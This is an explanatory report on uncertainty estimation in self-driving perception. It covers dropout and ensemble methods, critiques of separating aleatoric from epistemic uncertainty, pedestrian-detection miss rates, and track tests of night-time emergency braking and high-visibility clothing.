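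One way to get the samples is dropout. During training, the software randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise examples. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. If they leave it on and run the same image through repeatedly, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs. Their network needed 150 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time, so 50 runs one after another would have taken 7.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 100 metres in that time. They left a real-time version for later work.

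The more direct approach is to train an ensemble of several networks of the same design, each starting from different random weights and trained on the data in a different order. According to Feng and colleagues, five networks are generally enough, although the computing and memory required rise in proportion to the number of networks. Variants that require less have networks that share most of their layers and differ only in the last ones.

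The two estimates then add up. For T runs or networks, each with its own estimate ŷₜ and its own variance σₜ²,

Var(y) ≈ [mean of ŷₜ² − (mean of ŷₜ)²] + mean of σₜ²

The bracketed term is the epistemic part and the last term is the aleatoric part. Suppose three networks place the van at 20, 22 and 24 metres, each with a variance of 2. The variance of the three estimates is 2.7 and the average of the networks' own variances is 2, so the total variance is 4.7, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres.

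Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, used this formula to steer a one-fifth-scale car around an oval track. One network drove from the left camera, another from the right camera and a third from satellite positioning, and the car followed the network with the lowest total variance. They did not average the three commands, because if one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average can send the car straight into it. With a single network, the car crashed when unexpected noise corrupted the input, but with all three it stayed on the track even when several sensors failed. This suggests the method can handle broken sensors, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar roads, since the networks had learned from 100 laps of an oval track.

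Kendall and Gal also checked whether the two estimates behave as their definitions imply. They trained a depth network on 100, 200 and 400 photographs with laser-measured distances. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the network trained on 400 photographs on indoor scenes unlike its training data, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance barely changed.

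In their second experiment, they trained a network to label every pixel in street scenes, then tested it on indoor scenes. Its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, even though Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar images.

### Three estimates of one shape

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the shape beside the van is a pedestrian, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, the entropy in bits is

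H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For an ensemble, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probability, which splits into two parts:

H(average of pₘ) = average of H(pₘ) + I

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, the doubt that would remain on average if we knew which model was correct. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It measures how much the true answer would reveal about which model is correct, and is zero when all the models give the same probability. The table applies the formula to three models' predictions for one shape.

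| Probabilities from the three models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first two ensembles both give an average 50% chance of a pedestrian, so a planner that received only the average could not distinguish them. In the first, all three models predict 50%. In the second, the models predict 90%, 50% and 10%, and the disagreement between the first and last means at least one has learned something wrong. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit in both cases. In the second ensemble, the 90% and 10% predictions have entropies of only 0.47 bits each, so the average entropy of the three models is 0.65 bits, and the remaining 0.35 bits measure their disagreement.

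When all three models output 0.01, the total is close to zero and the epistemic part is exactly zero. If the shape is a person, all three models are badly wrong and the formula does not reveal the error. It would if even one model disagreed, as the last row shows, but networks with the same design and training images tend to have the same gaps.

*Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an ensemble agrees closely across a stretch with hardly any data, because the data on either side lead every model to draw the same curve through the gap. The paper therefore adds a third quantity, domain uncertainty, which measures how much an input differs from the training data without using any prediction. By this report's definitions, domain uncertainty is still epistemic, since more data would reduce it, but disagreement between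 models alone may not detect it.

### The pedestrian without a box

All of these calculations require the detector to have already picked something out. A typical detector scores many candidate locations, keeps those that score high enough, removes duplicates and outputs a list of boxes. A probabilistic detector then attaches an uncertainty to the class and position of each box. If every candidate location on a pedestrian scores too low, she gets no box and no uncertainty estimate, and the planner receives the same output as it would for an empty road.

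Even methods that make good use of box uncertainty cannot supply a box for a person if the detector never proposed one. *UncertaintyTrack* (2024) uses the uncertainty in each box's position to follow objects more reliably from frame to frame. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) discards boxes whose uncertainty is too high, which removes false alarms but may also remove correct detections.

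Kendall and Gal open their paper with the Williston crash and suggest that an uncertainty estimate would likely have prevented it. This is doubtful, because Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. Their own network does avoid the missing-box problem, because it assigns a class to every pixel and so gives every part of the road an uncertainty estimate.

It is difficult to turn pixel probabilities into the chance that a stretch of road is clear. If a patch contains 1,000 pixels, each with a 99.9% probability of being road, multiplying the probabilities gives only a 37% chance that the whole patch is road. Multiplying assumes that pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels are nearly always right or wrong together. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) found that a network of this type was consistently underconfident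 about clear road for that reason.

One detector estimates the probability of empty space directly. For each point in the image, the network predicts an intensity, which is the expected number of object centres per unit of area. Adding up the intensity over a region gives the expected number of objects in it, Λ. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of scattered events, the probability that the region is empty is e^(−Λ). If the strip of road beside a van has an expected count of 0.05 people, it is empty with a probability of about 95%. A planner could act on the 5% chance that someone is there, even if the detector has drawn no bounding box. A fuller version also predicts each object's size, because a person whose centre lies outside the strip may still have a leg in it.

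Riedlinger and colleagues tested this on street scenes from German cities. They drew 50 random patches in each image and compared the predicted probability that a patch was empty with how often the patches were empty. For patches of 1,000 pixels, the average gap was between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the network, where 1 is the worst possible. For two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, the gap was 0.99.

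The 0.99 shows that the usual detection scores cannot be converted into the probability a planner needs, but it isn't a rate of missed detections. Neither detector is built to output a probability that a patch is empty, so Riedlinger and colleagues derived one by treating scores at different locations much like the pixel probabilities. The derived probability was most likely near zero even though nearly all the patches were empty, so the error would reflect excessive doubt rather than missed pedestrians.

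The new detector also found objects less accurately, scoring 49% to 55% on the standard accuracy measure, against 59% for Faster R-CNN and 57% for CenterNet. Riedlinger and colleagues acknowledge that its estimate of empty space is mainly aleatoric. A network that has never learned to recognise people carrying mattresses could predict a low intensity where such a person is walking.

Another response is to train a separate monitor. *LFA* (2026) describes one that uses a detector's internal activity to flag frames in which the detector has probably missed something. During training, a frame counts as an error if even one labelled object has no matching box of the right class. Earlier monitors learned from the frame's average accuracy score, which could be high even when the detector had missed a person. The car could slow down in response to a flag, but the flag applies to the whole frame and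 doesn't show where the missed object is.

Both remedies depend on labels that mark every person. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked samples from four standard datasets, including the German street scenes that Riedlinger and colleagues used, and found objects missing from the original labels. An unlabeled person counts as empty road, both in training and when engineers check calibration.

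### Glare, occlusion and a new sensor

Which kind of uncertainty a particular hazard involves is less settled than the definitions suggest. Brando and colleagues list "occlusion" among the names that other authors use for aleatoric uncertainty. But there is an obvious case for calling it epistemic, because whether somebody is standing behind a van isn't random, and a camera on the nearest lamp post might show whether they are there.

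Both descriptions can be right, because they assume different sources of information. For a car limited to its own sensors, the uncertainty is aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that engineers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features, which in a car means adding a sensor. Some of the aleatoric uncertainty would then become epistemic until engineers had collected enough data from the new sensor to train the network.

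Glare can cause either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. If low sun has saturated the pixels where a pedestrian would appear, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because training cannot recover information the image doesn't contain. If the pixels still show her faintly but the network learned mostly from overcast days, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more sunny images would help. Classifying all glare as one type assumes which of these is happening.

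Even for a fixed set of sensors, researchers disagree about what "epistemic" should mean. *Position* (2025), a critique written with language models in mind, describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two opposite beliefs. In the van's case, one model would be certain that the shape is a person and another certain that it is not. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means how many explanations remain possible, because only two are left.

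### Do the two estimates measure different things?

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the most thorough test of whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, including dropout and ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each method, they ranked the images by aleatoric estimate and by epistemic estimate, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. All twelve correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

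Some correlation is expected, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set and therefore less well learned. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. The rest comes from the method. The formula's two outputs often carry nearly the same information, so an engineer who reads the first as "noisy" and the second as "unfamiliar" may be treating one measurement as two.

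*Position* (2026), a more recent critique, points out that in the same results the formula's aleatoric outputs are better at spotting unfamiliar images than its epistemic outputs, even though the epistemic estimate is meant for that task. This finding fits the doubling of aleatoric entropy that Kendall and Gal recorded on indoor scenes.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) argues that better estimation would not solve the problem. Researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more training data, but they measure it as mutual information, and Young proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. Suppose traffic police in another city use a hand signal that means either "stop" or "go", and the engineers have no reason to think either more likely. The car has trained only in its home city, where nobody uses the signal.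 The uncertainty about its meaning is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew the local rule would have none. A billion more miles at home would not reduce that uncertainty, but one observation in the other city would remove it.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that needs data from elsewhere. For a fleet that drives only in Europe, uncertainty about the motorised tricycle belongs mostly to the second part. If an unfamiliar case appears in only a small fraction of the training frames, as the mattress does, the total number of frames needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

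Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of this problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (about 0.53 bits). The ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats by the end, less than a thousandth of the correct value. The best hedge for each network was to output 50%, and all eight in each ensemble learned to do this. As in the top row of the table above, the formula then classes all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although more than half of it was epistemic.

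That collapse applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem. Driving ensembles usually learn from one fixed dataset, and for that case Young derives a different fault in a simplified linear model. The ensemble's disagreement grows with the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale, which has nothing to do with the road, quadruples the reported uncertainty. Neither result shows how far off a real pedestrian detector would be, but both are reasons to doubt that disagreement directly measures what a network doesn't know.

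### What the split is still good for

Few of the critics want to abandon the distinction. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend using a separate tool for each kind of uncertainty. They paired the entropy of an ordinary network with a method that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and the correlation between the two estimates fell to 0.15. The distance method had an advantage at spotting unfamiliar images because it was the only one they trained on the type of corrupted image used in the test. Its lead disappeared when the corruption became one step more severe. *JUCAL* also keeps both kinds of uncertainty and calibrates them jointly.

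*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that these two terms are used for far more than two quantities. It shows that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, but is still useful for choosing which examples to collect next, because it roughly tracks what the model would learn in the short run. Engineers would make that choice after the drive. Young's version of the split would also help them choose, by separating scenes that call for more ordinary driving data from those that call for data from a different city.

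A car on the road may not need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because slowing down is a sensible response to either. Mucsányi and colleagues' results for overall uncertainty are more favourable to learned systems. As they corrupted the ImageNet photographs more severely, accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25%, but most methods' uncertainty estimates remained almost as good at identifying wrong answers. With CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of images, the estimates deteriorated along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the larger training set may explain the difference. In both tests the network was given one image to classify, so neither could include a case where a detector fails to draw a box around a person.

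Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1, and braking always prevents the collision. At a 50% chance of a pedestrian, the best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a 1% chance, driving on has an expected loss of 10 and braking has one of 0.99, so the car should still brake. But entropy is about twelve times lower at 1% than at 50%, so a planner that slowed only for high entropy would drive on. A planner can brake at 1% only if it receives the estimate, and a detector that reports only high-scoring boxes will have discarded it.

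## Tests of pedestrian detection

Researchers can measure how often detectors miss people in this way. They run the detector on street images in which annotators have marked the pedestrians. The miss rate is the percentage of marked pedestrians for whom the detector produces no matching box. A detector can often be set to miss fewer people at the expense of more false alarms, so benchmarks measure the miss rate at fixed false-alarm rates. The usual score averages the miss rate at nine settings, from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image.

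Those settings allow too many false alarms for use in a car. With a camera recording 30 images a second, the strictest setting produces a false alarm about every three seconds and the loosest produces 30 a second. A car couldn't reasonably brake for each one, so it has to require either higher confidence, which means more misses in any one image, or agreement across several images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing detectors and conditions, but they don't measure how often a car overlooks people.

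### The human baseline

The Caltech pedestrian benchmark consists of 2.5 hours of video from a car driving through Los Angeles. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, used it to compare detectors with people. They asked experts to mark every pedestrian in the test images, which were shown in random order and without the frames before and after, so that the experts had no more information than a detector that sees one image at a time. When set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts. *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) made the same comparison on pairs of colour and thermal images. At about one false alarm per 50 images, the best detectors missed eight times as many people as the human annotators did.

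Both results are now out of date. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) presents a detector called LSFM with a miss rate of 0.87% on Caltech, against 0.88% for the human baseline, and describes this as the first time the baseline has been beaten. A difference of 0.01 percentage points is effectively a tie, but seven years earlier the gap had been tenfold. An undated leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *pedestrian detection on caltech*, still lists LSFM first.

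The result applies only to the benchmark's "reasonable" cases, which are people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, and all the Caltech footage is from daytime. The experts who provided the human baseline were not driving, and none was drunk or looking at a phone, so they did better than the average driver would. On the other hand, they saw only still images, while a driver sees people move. The corrected labels that Khan and colleagues used also share some boxes with the human baseline, which if anything favors the humans.

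The human baseline is more informative about the images than about drivers. If a person can find a pedestrian in a still image, the image contains enough evidence, and a detector that misses the pedestrian has not learned to use it. By that reasoning, most of the tenfold gap between detectors and the human baseline in 2016 was due to epistemic uncertainty.

### Distance and occlusion

A person who appears 100 pixels tall at 20 metres is 50 pixels tall at 40 metres and 25 at 80. *Too Far to See?* (2017) presented a detector designed to detect distant pedestrians and tested it on the Caltech pedestrian dataset. It missed 1.88% of nearby pedestrians and 41.85% of distant ones, while the next best detector missed about 60% of the distant ones.

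Zhang and colleagues examined the 148 people that a leading detector of 2016 missed when set to allow one false alarm per ten images. Many were small or partly hidden. Neither blur nor low contrast was correlated with a low detection score, although distant figures are often blurred or badly exposed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the detector had too few pixels to work with. A higher-resolution camera would therefore help.

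Failing to detect a distant pedestrian matters more at higher speeds. A car at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop if it responds within half a second and brakes hard, so if it misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, it still has nearly three seconds to detect them. At 110 km/h it needs about 75 metres, so it could not stop in time even if it detected the pedestrian at 60 metres.

Waiting helps less with occlusion, because a person behind a van may stay hidden until the last moment. On Caltech, the version of LSFM that reached roughly human performance on reasonable cases still missed 19.5% of heavily occluded pedestrians, those between 20% and 65% visible. In the dusk scene, the person whose shoulder and leg show at the edge of the van would either belong to this group or be too well hidden to be counted at all.

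### Darkness and weather

Detectors score worse on benchmarks with poor light and bad weather, but these benchmarks rarely isolate the cause. LSFM missed 18.7% of reasonable cases on TJU-Traffic, a dataset with day and night scenes and varied weather, compared with 4.7% on daytime scenes from cities across Europe. The two datasets also differ in their streets, cameras and crowds, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to rain or darkness. Zhang and colleagues' finding about contrast may not hold in fog, since it comes from daytime scenes in Los Angeles.

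Track tests can isolate the effect of darkness, because testers can repeat the same encounter by day and by night. The American Automobile Association (AAA) did this with four cars for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Automatic emergency braking is a form of driver assistance that brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not responded. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed its path at walking pace. In daylight, a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry and a Chevrolet Malibu avoided the dummy in all 15 runs. At night, on low beams and without street lighting, they avoided it in eight of 15. The speed, the dummy and its clothes were the same, so the seven collisions are a fairly direct measure of how much darkness impaired these systems.

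The fourth car, a Tesla Model 3, avoided the dummy in four of five runs at night and three of five by day. In all five daytime runs it warned the driver about two seconds before the predicted impact but never applied the emergency brakes. The test driver lifted off the accelerator, which slowed the car enough to avoid a collision in three runs. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The car had evidently detected something, so these collisions came from a later decision about braking, which a track test that recorded only collisions would not have shown.

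Night performance has improved quickly. When AAA ran the same test on 2019 versions of the four models, all 16 runs ended in a collision, with no warning and no braking. The newer cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. Between AAA's two tests, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tested 2022 models at night. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, the worst of them barely slowed or did not slow at all in several scenarios, while four models earned the top rating. Darkness itself has not changed since 2019, so more training or better sensors must have removed some of the loss that had looked unavoidable. AAA says manufacturers changed both hardware and software, and its tests cannot separate their effects.

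IIHS's research on real crashes suggests that the remaining gap is large. The institute found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. About 77% of American pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

### Unfamiliar streets

Khan and colleagues also tested detectors on cities they had not trained on, and their results roughly show how much a detector's misses depend on its training data. The table shows LSFM's miss rate on the same Caltech test after training on different data. City Persons contains street scenes from 27 German cities, and Euro City Persons is a larger collection from 31 European cities.

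| Training data | Reasonable cases | Small figures (50–75 pixels) | Heavily occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Persons | 11.7% | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| Euro City Persons | 13.1% | 16.3% | 33.1% |
| Caltech | 3.1% | 3.4% | 35.8% |
| Euro City Persons, then Caltech | 1.0% | 0.2% | 19.5% |

Training on European streets and then on Los Angeles produced about 90% fewer misses in reasonable cases than training in Germany alone, which suggests that most of the misses after German training were epistemic. It also removed nearly all the misses of small figures, but the column for small figures excludes the even smaller ones that *Too Far to See?* reported as hard to detect.

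The last column shows that, with more varied training, the detector missed about half as many heavily occluded people in the same images. This is more surprising, because researchers often treat occlusion as aleatoric. The visible part of the body must often have been enough to identify a person. Caltech's own training images barely helped with heavy occlusion, perhaps because they contain too few examples of it. Khan and colleagues say that driving datasets in general give a model very little exposure to heavy occlusion. Some of the 19.5% still missed may be impossible to detect from those pixels with any amount of training, but the experiment does not show how many.

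Part of the improvement may also come from learning how annotators draw boxes rather than from recognizing pedestrians better. A detector's box counts as a match only if it overlaps the labelled box enough, and Zhang and colleagues found that box placement differs between datasets. A detector trained on Caltech learns how that dataset's annotators place boxes as well as what pedestrians look like in Los Angeles.

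A detector that does well on the dataset it was trained on may do worse on another. When trained and tested on Caltech, LSFM missed half as many people as an older detector, Pedestron (3.1% against 6.2%). When both were trained on German streets and tested on Caltech, LSFM missed more than Pedestron (11.7% against 8.8%) and came last of the four detectors compared. LSFM came first when the detectors were trained on the wider European collection and tested on the German one, and Khan and colleagues conclude that it generalises well. But when it was trained on the German collection and tested on the wider one, it missed 42.1% of people who appeared small in the image, against 9.9% when it was trained on the wider collection.

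People can also be unfamiliar to a detector because of their posture. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their 2016 detector gave low scores to cyclists and to people seen from the side. They suspected the cause was the training images, in which most people are walking along the pavement, parallel to the car. Someone crossing the road appears side-on, so if they were right, the training images included relatively few of the people most likely to be hit. They did not test this hypothesis by adding more side views.

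### Reflective clothing

Reflective strips on the arms, legs and joints help human drivers to recognise a moving person quickly. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) tested whether they also help automatic braking. Three 2023 cars approached a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark, with no added light or with 10 or 20 lux on the crosswalk (US federal guidance recommends 20). The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips.

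A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much of their speed the Honda and the Mazda lost on average with their low beams on.

| Car and added light | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
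| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

When the dummy wore black, more light helped both the Honda and the Mazda, as expected if the problem was a dim image. When it wore reflective strips, neither car slowed at any light level. That looks epistemic, as if the systems had not learned the pattern by which people recognize someone walking. But bright reflections might also have overwhelmed the cameras, in which case the images may not have contained the pattern. IIHS says it is not clear why the two systems struggled. The Forester's only collision was also with the dummy in strips, though it had slowed by 82%. Its record shows that a production car can handle this clothing, whatever caused the other two cars' failures.

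The CR-V had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", in an earlier night test. The dummy in the standard version of that test wears a black shirt and blue trousers. A good score in that test was weak evidence of how well the car would detect pedestrians in other clothes, just as a good score on German streets was weak evidence of performance in Los Angeles.

AAA then tested a dummy in the full high-visibility shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. The outfit did not worsen the results in daylight. At night, the Accord had avoided the ordinary dummy in two runs out of five, but it hit the high-visibility one at full speed in all five, without a warning. The Malibu improved from one out of five to three, the Tesla improved from four to five, and the Camry avoided both dummies every time. Across the four cars, the number of successful night runs rose from 12 out of 20 to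 13, a slight improvement that hides the Accord's failure in every run with the outfit.

The Accord braked in three of its ten night runs, all among the five with the ordinary dummy. With so few runs, that split would occur by chance about one time in twelve even if clothing made no difference. IIHS's similar result with another Honda makes chance a less likely explanation.

These tests are evidence that a detection system can fail abruptly, and for a reason that a driver would not guess. They do not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, because emergency braking is a backup for a person who is supposed to be watching. If the system does not brake, the driver is no worse off than without it, unless they have come to rely on it.

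### Children and skin tone

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more than others. They ran eight research detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets of street scenes. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. The detectors' average miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps were much smaller for gender (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points).

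The gap for children is large. A child 1.2 metres tall takes up about two-thirds as many pixels in height as an adult of 1.75 metres at the same distance, so some of the gap may arise because small figures are harder to detect. Better cameras would help with this. Li and colleagues left out anyone under 50 pixels tall, which reduces the effect of size but may not remove it. Children may also be rarer in the training images, in which case adding more pictures of them would help. Comparing results for children and adults of equal height in pixels would help to separate the two causes.

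The reassuring figure for skin tone is based on much less evidence, 3,513 labels from one American dataset, because the European datasets contained too few dark-skinned people to compare. That dataset mixes day and night, and an average over both can hide a difference. Li and colleagues found only a small overall gap between men and women, but at night the detectors missed noticeably more women than men. All the comparisons also exclude people who were far away or largely hidden, who are the hardest to detect in any group.

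The detectors were published models that anyone can download, and a company's own system may have smaller or larger gaps. In brighter scenes, the detectors could be both more accurate and fairer, which suggests a remedy that doesn't require trading one for the other.

### From a missed frame to a collision

Missing a pedestrian in one image does not necessarily lead to a crash. Suppose ten people each appear in 100 frames of video. One detector misses each person in ten scattered frames. Another finds nine of the people in every frame and never finds the tenth. Both have a miss rate of 10%, so a benchmark that scores images separately would rank them equal. In a car that tracks people from frame to frame, the first detector's misses would be nearly harmless because the car would lose track of each person only briefly, but a car using the second detector would drive into the tenth person.

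Chance and noise tend to produce scattered misses, while a gap in what the system has learned tends to produce the same miss repeatedly. The Accord's night runs seem to show both. Its results with the ordinary dummy varied from run to run under nearly identical conditions, but it failed every time the dummy wore the high-visibility outfit. A low miss rate per image is therefore less reassuring if the remaining misses are epistemic. Caltech's video has about 150 labelled frames for each pedestrian, so researchers could also count how many people a detector never finds, or finds too late.

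Detecting a pedestrian late can be almost as bad as not detecting them at all. In one run with the ordinary dummy, the Accord began braking 5.9 metres away and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. In another, it began braking 8.9 metres away and stopped about a metre short of the dummy. The difference in when braking began was roughly a quarter of a second, or seven or eight frames of ordinary video.

Standard scores also weight all misclassifications equally. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, point out that mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter, while mistaking a person for a pole may be critical. Mistaking a child for a dog is also worse than the reverse. A detector that mistakes a person for a pole or a child for a dog has still found an object, and a car that avoids all solid obstacles might still stop, but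 it would predict the object's movement from the wrong class.

These benchmarks also test detectors on single camera images, without the radar, lidar and tracking that most driverless cars add. The miss rates they report are probably far higher than those of a complete driverless system, but measuring the difference requires other evidence.

### Do uncertainty estimates flag the misses?

In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses uncertainty estimates to help detect objects its neural network misses. In a driving simulator, the network turned images from six cameras into a map of the car's surroundings. When the network's uncertainty rose above a threshold, a second program applied written commonsense rules. For example, if several vehicles ahead had changed lanes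 at the same place and no junction explained it, the program inferred that something was blocking the road.

The uncertainty estimate came from evidential deep learning, which needs only one network and one run, unlike an ensemble. For each class c the network outputs a number α_c, roughly the amount of evidence for that class. With C classes,

probability of class c = α_c / Σα and epistemic uncertainty = C / Σα

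Suppose the only classes are "obstacle" and "clear road". If the network outputs 1 for each, each has a probability of 50% and the epistemic uncertainty is 1, its highest value in this example. If it outputs 50 for each, the probabilities are still 50%, but the epistemic uncertainty is only 0.02, because there is plenty of evidence, split evenly between the classes. An unfamiliar object should produce little evidence for either class, and therefore high epistemic uncertainty.

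Kimbrell and colleagues then put animals, which the network had never seen in training, on the road. On its own, the network detected none of them, although its accuracy was still 93% in the first simulated town and 94% in the second because few frames contained an animal. With the rules added, the system detected 29% of the animals in the first town and 33% in the second, without any false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the missed animals to the uncertainty estimate, which did not rise high enough to trigger the rules in every frame that needed them. The rules themselves were not the main obstacle, since the system found every obstruction in an earlier test with stopped vehicles, where the rules ran all the time. In every recording from that test, however, traffic was changing lanes around the obstruction.

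The same approach worked better for noise than for unfamiliar objects, at least in this simulator. Kimbrell and colleagues degraded the network that read traffic lights and used its aleatoric uncertainty as the trigger. The share of red lights recognised rose from between 42% and 79%, depending on the town, to between 77% and 99%. The two tests used different tasks and different ways of setting the threshold, so the comparison is only suggestive. With a lower threshold, the system might have detected more of the animals, but it would have run the rules more often.

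The animals are an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliar pedestrians. A person carrying a mattress still has legs and a head that a detector might recognise, so the network might do better than zero. But the rules could do worse, because they detected animals from the way other vehicles steered around them. There would be no such evidence on the street at dusk, with one parked van and no other traffic.

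## Tests of predicting what people will do and acting on doubt

After detecting a pedestrian, a car still has to estimate where she will go. According to *AGMA* (2026), a paper on forecasting how pedestrians move, people's intentions and interactions are too varied for a single predicted path to be realistic. Forecasters therefore estimate the probabilities of many possible paths.

### Several paths for one person

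The usual output is a short list of paths with weights, which *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) describes as the de facto standard in driving. Mathematically, it is a mixture of bell curves:

P(τ) = Σₖ wₖ N(τ; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here τ is a future path, μₖ is the average path for option k, and Σₖ describes how far the person might stray from it. The weight wₖ is the probability of that option, and the weights add up to 1. The forecaster in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) uses two seconds of a pedestrian's positions and body pose to produce six options for the next four seconds. Some forecasters start with 64 paths, and later stages keep only the few needed.

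The uncertainty about which path the woman waiting at the kerb will take is aleatoric. More training data would make the weight given to each path more accurate, but would not let the car predict her choice with certainty.

Uncertainty about unfamiliar behaviour is epistemic. The weights that a model assigns to its list of possible paths add up to 1 even if none of those paths resembles what the person is about to do, so the weights don't show that an option is missing. The data on pedestrians has large gaps. Of the 17 intention datasets that Fang and colleagues surveyed, only one covers crashes, and the earliest contains just four pedestrians.

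A common test of forecasters is the miss rate, the share of scenes in which every predicted path ends too far from where the person went. A forecaster passes if one path ends close enough, even if it gave that path a weight of 1%. A low miss rate therefore shows that the forecaster usually included a path ending near the right place, but not that it gave that path enough weight to affect a planner's decision.

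### Keeping only the likeliest path

The planner in the texting study receives only the average path of the most likely option, without the other five paths or the estimate of how far the person might stray. As a result, it can plan for the less likely outcome. Suppose the forecaster gives a weight of 30% to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and splits the remaining 70% equally among five slightly different ways of crossing. Each crossing path has a weight of 14%, so the planner assumes that she will wait, although the forecast gives a 70% chance that she will cross.

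In *Watch out for the risky actors*, Jha, Miao and colleagues (2021) make almost the same extra-risk claim as the one examined here. They write that it is "not surprising that the risk is amplified" when a learned system drives, because of aleatoric and epistemic noise. They list unclear or suddenly changed intentions, noisy measurements and undetected pedestrians as causes. These are all plausible, but the paper doesn't compare a learned system with human drivers.

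In their case study, a simulated car follows another that changes lane and later brakes hard. The simulator supplies perfect detection, and a simple linear model predicts one path for each vehicle, so this study does not test a learned forecaster either. The prediction error rose sharply at both manoeuvres, as expected from a linear model. Their risk score measures how much another road user changes the car's planned path. It is a useful guide to which road users to watch, but it is not a probability of harm.

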